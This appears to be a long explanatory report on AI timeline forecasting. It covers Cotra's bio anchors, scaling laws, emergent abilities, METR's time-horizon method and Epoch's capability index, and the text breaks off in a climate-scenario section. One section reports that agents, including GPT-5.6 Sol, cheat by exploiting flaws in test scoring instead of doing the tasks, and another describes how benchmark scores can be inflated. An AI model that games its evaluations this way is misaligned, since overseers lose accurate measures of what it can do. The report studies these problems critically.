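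Critics objected early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that computation in nature is little help in predicting when people will build AI, and that a new approach could make the whole calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the draft explicitly did not make. In a separate essay, he defended the method as a way to put bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that the model amounted mostly to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that its forecast of better algorithms relied on one paper about image recognition.

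Cotra had conceded some of this in advance. She thought her model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance in the long term, because researchers would probably find other ways to build it. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and invited readers to change her assumptions.

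*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), published in August 2022, moved Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. It also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, from 18% in the draft. Her reasons included surprisingly fast AI progress and the possibility that training with short horizons would be enough. Any later work that cited 2050 as her view was out of date.

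The algorithm estimate turned out to be the weakest input. Its main source had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower pace, equivalent to efficiency growing by roughly 30% a year, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test but could not yet do so for a transformative model. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives a later figure of 200% a year, or a tripling. Alexander explains that progress had been slower on image recognition because it was an easy task with less room for improvement. In the shortcut above, tripling efficiency every year brings the date forward from 2049 to 2035 without changing the anchors.

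Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. But overall, she and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. When another analyst put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for general AI.

Horizon length is harder to check. Cotra's H concerns how long it takes to get useful feedback during training, while METR's time horizon measures how long a task a finished system can complete. Alexander treats METR's figure as a measurement of H, and concludes that the seconds-long horizon is ruled out because AI systems now complete tasks that take people hours. But developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word, which provides feedback almost immediately. The success of these models on hours-long tasks seems, if anything, to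 favour the shorter horizons.

People still disagree about whether Cotra made one bad estimate or used a bad method. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply to Alexander, argues that the method was bad. Averaging several estimates reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the process that produced them has no connection with the truth. The reply also declares Cotra wrong and Yudkowsky right, which is premature because transformative AI has not yet arrived. Later data have shown that Cotra's efficiency estimate was much too low, but not yet whether the anchors were any good.

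### Scaling laws that changed within two years

The number of data points in Cotra's formula came from another early result, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes to measure how smoothly prediction error falls with scale, and worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about five times larger and slightly less than twice as much data.

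"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was fairly cautious, and stated in an appendix that there was no solid theoretical understanding of the laws. Even so, developers built models in line with its recommendation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of data.

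In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for about three times as much of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much computation as Gopher and beat it on most tests with a quarter of the parameters.

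Cotra had assumed, based largely on Kaplan and colleagues, that the data needed grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. A model ten times larger would then need about six times as much data. In her 2022 update, she noted that under the newer result it would need ten times as much. On its own, this change would have raised her estimate of the computation required and made her forecast date later.

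The newer result also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and repeated one of its three methods of analysis. The published formula fitted the reconstructed data poorly. Its margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The refitted formula agreed with DeepMind's other two methods. This corrected the published numbers and made the main recommendation, about 20 tokens per parameter, more credible.

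The term "scaling laws" thus covers claims of very different strength. The smooth fall in error has held up well, but the advice on how to spend computation lasted about two years. Even the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies only to getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may instead train a small model for much longer, because small models cost less to run. In 2024 Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. A forecaster who used the 20-to-1 ratio to estimate its training data would have guessed too low by a factor of more than 90.

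### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A model's abilities may not improve smoothly even when its error falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On their charts, scores for tasks such as arithmetic stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

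Policy researchers quickly took up this idea. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), for example, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and gave this as one reason to regulate the most advanced models.

By then, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came instead from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the full answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 70% accuracy per token, this rises to about 3%, and at 90% it rises to about 35%. Steady improvement on individual tokens therefore looks like a sudden jump when researchers score only full answers.

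When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic tasks, the scores of GPT-3 models rose much more smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image models appear to improve suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

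Each paper's claims were more careful than its reputation suggests. Wei and colleagues noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their work did not show that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Anyone who cites "mirage" as a refutation leaves out that caveat. In 2024, Du, Zeng and colleagues reported that some abilities appeared only once a model's prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scores.

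Partial-credit scores can give forecasters early warning that an ability is emerging. But if a task is useful or dangerous only when every step is right, people will experience the sudden jump that appears in the exact-match score. It seems that some jumps are predictable with better measures, but that nobody has shown this for all of them.

### A careful trial with a short shelf life

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools was much more rigorous than a speculative draft, but people still drew broader conclusions from it than its result supported. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, each expected to take about two hours. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in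 AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before they started, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer. The result was only just distinguishable from no effect, but it clearly contradicted all three predictions.

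METR said the trial did not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers. The programmers in the trial knew their code extremely well, which left less for an AI tool to add, and their projects had high standards that the tools often failed to meet. People still cited the 19% figure as a general finding about AI and programming, and kept citing it after much stronger tools had replaced those tested.

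METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. For programmers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so it would be a mistake to simply replace the first trial's "19% slower" with "18% faster".

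The follow-up also had a problem that the first trial had mostly avoided. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with these tasks, so the estimates of the speedup are probably too low. METR thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considered the new data weak evidence of how much, and decided to change the design. On whether AI speeds up AI research, the follow-up weakens the main randomised evidence for a slowdown but doesn't reliably show how large any speedup is.

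### When dismissal is the mistake

Ignoring speculative work until somebody confirms it can be as harmful as treating it as settled. Cotra's draft was unreviewed and full of guesses, but it correctly identified computation as a main driver of progress and came close on how fast spending would grow. Someone who dismissed it in 2020 and assumed that AI would stay roughly the same would have been much less prepared than someone who took its 2050 forecast literally.

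Alexander calls a common form of this mistake the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. People notice that a forecast could be wrong and conclude that they can carry on as if nothing will happen, even though the forecast could be wrong in either direction. Here, the errors in the inputs made the date too late, and Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

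Forecasters sometimes dismiss their own work too. *Updating my AI timelines* is a post by a forecaster who had built a model that predicted human-level language models by 2030. He still expected some language problems to remain a strong barrier, but changed his mind after using systems such as ChatGPT. He wrote that he should perhaps have trusted his model.

The most useful critics of the draft reran its model with different inputs. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn kept most of the model and adjusted the parts he thought were wrong. He expected faster progress in algorithms and argued that the model understated its uncertainty because it used single values for important quantities that should have been ranges. Both points have held up well, though he had two more years of data than Cotra.

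Some people think Cotra should never have published a date. A commenter on the reply to Alexander said he had left the estimate out of a 2015 report on the market for carbon fibre in cars, because reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold. He mapped out possible developments and how to respond to each instead. This is sensible when no number could help anyone decide. But Cotra's readers could find her mistake because she had published her inputs and a spreadsheet for changing them. It might have been better to publish the model with its 2040, 2050 and 2090 medians side by side and no headline date. By 2026, even that range would have looked too late.

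### Tests for a reader

Before relying on an influential early result, a forecaster can ask these questions:

- **Do the researchers still stand by the number?** Their later posts, corrections and replies to comments are often more informative than the original paper. Cotra's change of mind took the form of a forum post, so someone who checked only for a new version of the draft would have missed it.
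- **Has anyone independent reproduced it?** It matters what they repeated. Besiroglu and colleagues checked DeepMind's analysis using DeepMind's own data, so their work could not reveal a flaw in the training runs. For many forecasting models there is no such check at all, and Sarma and colleagues list independent validation of influential models among the things the field lacks.
- **How many separate sets of data are there?** Ten reports that cite one experiment provide the evidence of one experiment. It also helps to search for the finding together with words such as "failed" or "no effect", since critical papers may be missing from the usual reference lists.
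- **Do the original conditions still hold?** A study of AI tools ages with the tools, and advice on how to divide computation depends on what the developer is trying to minimise.
- **Which input did the researchers study least?** Cotra named hers. Changing that input by a plausible amount shows whether the conclusion depends on it.
- **What would replace the number?** If the alternative is an unstated guess, a speculative estimate with visible assumptions may still be the better choice, provided that the forecast labels it as speculative and gives its date.

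## Turning measurements into a projection

Cotra had to guess how much computation a transformative system would need. A projection from METR's time horizon is simpler because it starts from tasks that AI systems have already completed and needs only a growth rate. Choosing that rate and deciding how far to trust the measurements behind it take much longer than the arithmetic, which takes a few minutes.

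### From task times to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

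When several people finish a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. METR leaves out failed attempts, which made up about half of all attempts on tasks longer than a minute.

An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a computer scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a larger family less weight. For example, a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

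METR next fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The fit picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Rearranging the formula gives the time horizon at any other success rate p:

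time horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. These horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 17% chance on a task that takes a month of working time. The 17% figure is pure extrapolation, since none of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours.

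A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with some failures but not others.

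Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on who checks the work. The discussion around Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* compares a researcher, who can keep the good results and discard the rest, with a company that sends the output straight to customers. The company needs to know the time horizon at a much higher success rate, but the data provide little information about that.

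*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers one way to estimate them. It considers whether an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time the task takes a human. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one, and for Opus 4.6 it is ten times shorter, so a constant failure rate seems too simple. The half-life curve also gives a much longer time horizon than METR's at high reliability. For a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, it gives a 99% time horizon of about ten minutes, whereas METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 20 seconds.

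### From time horizons to a doubling time

The next step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. On a logarithmic scale every doubling covers the same distance, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and the slope gives the doubling time.

Two models are enough to show how a doubling time is calculated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of 228 tasks, gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is a 91-fold increase, or about 6.5 doublings, in 32 months, so the horizon doubled roughly every 150 days. A line through all the leading models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

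METR calculates its margins of error by resampling. It draws task families at random from its set, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve and repeats all of this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023.

The slope is more certain than any single time horizon because much of the error affects every model's time horizon similarly. If METR chose tasks that are unusually hard for AI, every time horizon will be too short, which lowers the line without changing its slope much. A constant error also has little effect on a projected date. Even if every time horizon were ten times too long, correcting this would delay the date by only 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days each.

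Errors that vary with task length are more harmful, because they change the slope of the trend line. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, time horizons doubled about every 70 days. On their own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. They think the difference arose mainly because the public set's time estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models look worse than they were. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them, so a similar error could occur among the longest tasks.

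### Projecting to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human work, or 167 hours, as their target. New employees often start producing value after about a month, so a system with this time horizon might be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires, as a person does.

Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings (log₂(167 ÷ 12)). The dates below count from the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. The last column starts from the model's 80% time horizon of 70 minutes, which needs 7.2 doublings to reach 167 hours, and assumes that this horizon grows at the same rate.

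| Doubling time | Models in the fit | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | February 2028 | December 2029 |

The assumption in the last column had support in early 2025, when Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%. The wider gap for Opus 4.6 could mean that the 80% horizon has since grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, although part of the gap may come from the curve fit.

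The table combines numbers from before and after a correction. METR published the doubling times in January 2026, then found that its fitting method included an unintended penalty on steep curves. Removing the penalty in March lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 12-hour starting value includes this correction. The doubling times don't, so they are probably a little too short. In the two-model example, taking 20% off the last time horizon would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, which would move the June 2027 date by less than a month.

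In the original 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues projected with 80% confidence that the 167-hour mark would fall much later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030 (their introduction extends this to mid-2031). Even the slowest row of the table gives an earlier date, because growth sped up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours just under a year later, which is about 100 days per doubling. Their 80% interval covered sampling error around a fixed trend but, as they warned, not changes in the trend. They added that the date could be 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster 2024–2025 pace continued.

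Anyone repeating the calculation should start from METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The summary is a poor source for the numbers, because it gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months instead of seven.

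### Where the trend line starts

The rows differ only in the year the line starts, but their dates in the 50% column are 13 months apart. Resampling can't determine which starting year is right.

Starting the trend in 2019 makes use of the longest record, but METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the 196-day figure combines old measurements with new ones. Those early models also had time horizons of seconds or minutes, and tasks that short, such as answering a one-step question, have little in common with debugging a program for a day.

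A trend that starts in 2024 better reflects current training methods but is fitted to fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it contained only seven leading models. METR published no interval for the 89-day figure. Choosing the start date after seeing the data can also exaggerate the trend, just as measuring a share's gain from its lowest price exaggerates its performance.

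The choice of tasks affects the slope too. Switching from the older set of tasks to the new one shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two figures measure slightly different trends.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason to be careful about the fast pace. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed results for 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement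 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which could have made progress look faster than it was.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the rise from one hour to 12 hours happened entirely above the easy stretch and was still fast. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but they fit a doubling time between 89 and 131 days better than one of 196 days. The 196-day figure is still useful as a scenario in which growth returns to its longer-run average.

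### Statistical and structural uncertainty

Statistical uncertainty is what limited data would leave even if the model were right. Resampling measures it well. Structural uncertainty comes from a wrong model or a measure that doesn't capture what it is meant to, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it.

METR tested part of the structural uncertainty by analysing Opus 4.6's results in other reasonable ways. The table shows the delay to the 167-hour date that each analysis implies.

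| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon | Delay at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | None |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 2 months |
| Use other curves | As low as 8 hours | Up to 3 months |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 7.6 hours | 3 months |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours | 3 months |
| Make both of the last two changes | About 5.3 hours | 5 months |

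In the second row, giving the model a better record surprisingly lowers its 50% time horizon. The logistic curve gives very short tasks a success rate close to 100%. If the model fails a few of them, the curve has to become flatter to fit, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which also nearly doubles the 80% time horizon, to more than two hours.

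The correction for task lengths is the least certain. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which still leaves room for large errors. The tasks rated longest are more likely than others to have been overestimated, so the strongest models probably get too much credit. METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the results changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave a reduction of 25% to 40% for Opus 4.6, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The results for models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so the correction would make the trend line less steep as well as lower its end.

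All these alternatives make the projected date later. Most stay within METR's existing interval for Opus 4.6, and none matters as much as the choice between 89 and 196 days. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Resampling captures only part of this uncertainty, because it reuses tasks METR already has and can't account for types of work missing from them.

Exponential growth is a structural assumption too. METR compared it with a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better. It rejected an S-shaped trend because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR notes that tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

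### A handful of tasks

Far fewer than 228 tasks decide a result. Strong models pass nearly all the short tasks, so a new model's time horizon depends mainly on the tasks near the limit of its abilities. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that leading models in 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

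One of the paper's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, wrote that time horizons are easy to interpret but use data inefficiently, and that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable margins of error. This describes the trade-off fairly, but 14 tasks still provide limited information.

METR tested the concern about public material by leaving out the public tasks. For most models, this changed the 50% time horizon by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning problems that Opus 4.6 solved in almost all of its attempts and Opus 4.5 in at most half. Anthropic said it had not trained on these problems, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the result to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimisation tasks. Even if this is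 right, a few tasks of one type accounted for nearly five hours of a 12-hour time horizon.

The software that runs the tests also affects the result. When METR moved the same tasks to different software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are well within the intervals, but a forecaster comparing two models tested on different software could easily mistake the difference for progress.

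### When the agent cheats

Agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand. Several people then review these runs and decide how to score them. For a long time, this correction was minor.

When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the scoring of runs in which the model cheated became the main source of uncertainty. The 50% time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs. Counting them as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

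Starting from these figures changes the projection a lot. If the time horizon was 11 hours in late June 2026 and doubles every 131 days, it would reach the 167-hour target in November 2027. If it was 71 hours, it would get there in December 2026, and if it was 270 hours, the model had already passed the target. The earlier projection from Opus 4.6 implied a leading time horizon of 20 to 36 hours by late June, so we can't tell from the result which doubling time was right.

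A strict score seems best for forecasting useful work, since a customer gains nothing from a program that only appears to pass its tests. Someone worried about what an agent could do on purpose may also need the other figures, because finding a flaw in a scoring system takes skill, and a model that puts its effort into finding one may be able to complete some of the tasks honestly.

### Do software tasks stand for other work?

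The work in most jobs is messier than METR's tasks, because people must find out what is wanted, deal with colleagues and produce something that another person will judge. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether conditions change during the task. AI performed worse on messier tasks, even after the researchers controlled for task length.

No model in the original METR paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline result because, if these tasks are closer to what software engineers do, the main graph shows AI at its best and leaves out its ordinary performance.

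The paper found that messiness lowered scores but didn't slow the trend. Success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no plateau on the messier half. If this still holds, messiness delays the projected date by a fixed number of doublings. But even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

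The projection also depends on whose time METR measures. The people it timed were skilled but new to the code. Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of problems from METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results matched the contractors' times. Measured in an experienced maintainer's time, the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. Reaching a month of the maintainer's work would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which moves the projected date from June 2027 to between April and December 2028. This adjustment is rough because it comes from few problems, but it is larger than any in the table of analysis choices.

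The November update tests judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error on problems that a computer can check, but this is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Progress may well be slower on such work, although one round of results can't establish a rate.

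In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that real research tasks give far shorter time horizons than METR's trend suggests, and that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the trend predicted. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because those are the ones a computer can score.

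Naam's evidence is closer to the work that matters, but employees choose which tasks to give an AI, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. As models improve, people give them harder problems, so success rates can stay flat while ability rises. Four months is also a short period for estimating a trend. His data are a strong reason not to read a 12-hour time horizon as 12 hours of ordinary research, but they are weaker evidence that progress is slow. Companies could measure progress more reliably by giving each new model the same sample of real tasks.

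A forecaster can therefore use the June 2027 date only for work that resembles METR's tasks. For software work in an established company, the adjustment for experienced staff gives a rough range of later dates. Work that depends mainly on judgement has no measured doubling time to extrapolate.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a second measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finds the values that best fit all the published scores:

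expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

METR uses the same S-shaped curve, but it sets a task's difficulty in advance from how long people take to complete it, while Epoch AI works out a benchmark's difficulty from how well the models do on it.

The index can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. If GPT-4 and a later model share one benchmark, and the later model and its successor share another, the index can place all three on one scale. Researchers can therefore drop a benchmark once every model scores near the top, and still continue the series. However, the scale has no natural unit. GPT-5 scores 150, but nobody can convert this directly into hours of work or a share of jobs.

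Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167, which makes the rate since GPT-5 in August 2025 about 16 points a year. Progress looks like it accelerated once, in 2024, and has been steady since.

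Growth in time horizons sped up at about the same time. The chart in the UN panel's report shows them growing about 40% faster from October 2024. This agreement with the index makes it less likely that the acceleration comes from METR's human times or its small set of long tasks, since the index doesn't rely on either.

But agreement would be more convincing if the measures were independent. Both test the same leading models, and both rely heavily on questions whose answers are easy to check, which are also the questions developers can most easily train for. Suppose a forecaster gives each measure a 30% chance of overstating progress in real work. If the errors were independent, the chance that both overstate it would be 9%. If both would go wrong for the same reason, the chance is still 30%, so adding the second measure doesn't lower it.

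Different sources sometimes use the same data. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, for example, takes its figures directly from METR's analysis. Forecasters also use ECI scores to estimate time horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. If ECI rises 14 points a year and time horizons double every 131 days, five points correspond to about one doubling. Time horizons estimated this way will always agree with ECI because they are calculated from it.

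The index can also grow at different speeds for one company and for the field. In a study of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, METR used the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

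METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence that AI speeds up AI research than Anthropic's self-assessments are, because outside investigators saw internal data. It probably deserves a low grade instead of a very low one. The assessment reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers therefore can't check the conclusion.

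The public index shows no comparable acceleration up to September 2026. One possible reason is that the systems behind Anthropic's recent gains were unreleased. Anthropic may also have been catching up with the leaders, which would raise its pace without raising the best score in the field. The public pace is the better starting point for forecasting what customers will be able to buy. For forecasting what will first exist inside a company, the faster pace is a serious alternative. If it holds, every date in the 167-hour table is too late.

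## Stating what a projection depends on

The projected date of June 2027 for month-long tasks assumes a steady doubling time. That in turn assumes that AI companies keep buying more computing power, keep finding better algorithms and face no new legal limits. A reader who doesn't know these conditions can't tell whether a later event, such as a fall in investment, should change the date. AI forecasters can learn how to state such conditions from climate scientists' methods and mistakes.

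### Pathways and models

Climate scientists write several emissions pathways, each a possible course for emissions up to 2100, and research teams run their own climate models on the same pathways. Comparing the results across pathways shows how much future warming depends on human choices. When models give different results for the same pathway, it is mostly because scientists don't fully know how the climate responds to emissions.

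The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave best estimates for warming by the end of the century, relative to 1850–1900, of 1.8°C on a low-emissions pathway, 2.7°C on an intermediate one (range 2.1°C to 3.5°C) and 4.4°C on the highest. For 2021 to 2040, the best estimate was 1.5°C or 1.6°C on every pathway. The choice of pathway therefore makes little difference to projections for the 2030s, but it affects projections for 2100 more than the choice of model does.

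### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the highest of the four main pathways in the 2010s, named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that human influence would add to the climate by 2100. Its creators meant it as a high-emissions case, but the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientists and journalists widely described it as business as usual. Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that this label suggests a likely outcome if societies make no concerted effort to cut emissions.

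In a January 2020 *Nature* commentary, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to the label. RCP8.5 assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100, whereas projected warming under existing policies was roughly 3°C. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

Some climate scientists were unimpressed. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) pointed out that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term but thought the change "just not very substantive".

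Others defended RCP8.5 itself. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, found that it matched total past emissions to within 1% and was also the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that lower pathways better matched expected emissions from fossil fuels. In their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm and colleagues still held that RCP8.5 was "neither problematic nor misleading".

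A close match with past emissions is weak evidence about 2100, because the emissions pathways had barely separated by 2020. RCP8.5 can still be useful for testing whether a flood barrier would survive a bad outcome. But calling it "business as usual" presented an assumption about emissions as a prediction, and anyone who then used it to plan for the expected outcome would have used the wrong number.

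### When some of the models run too hot

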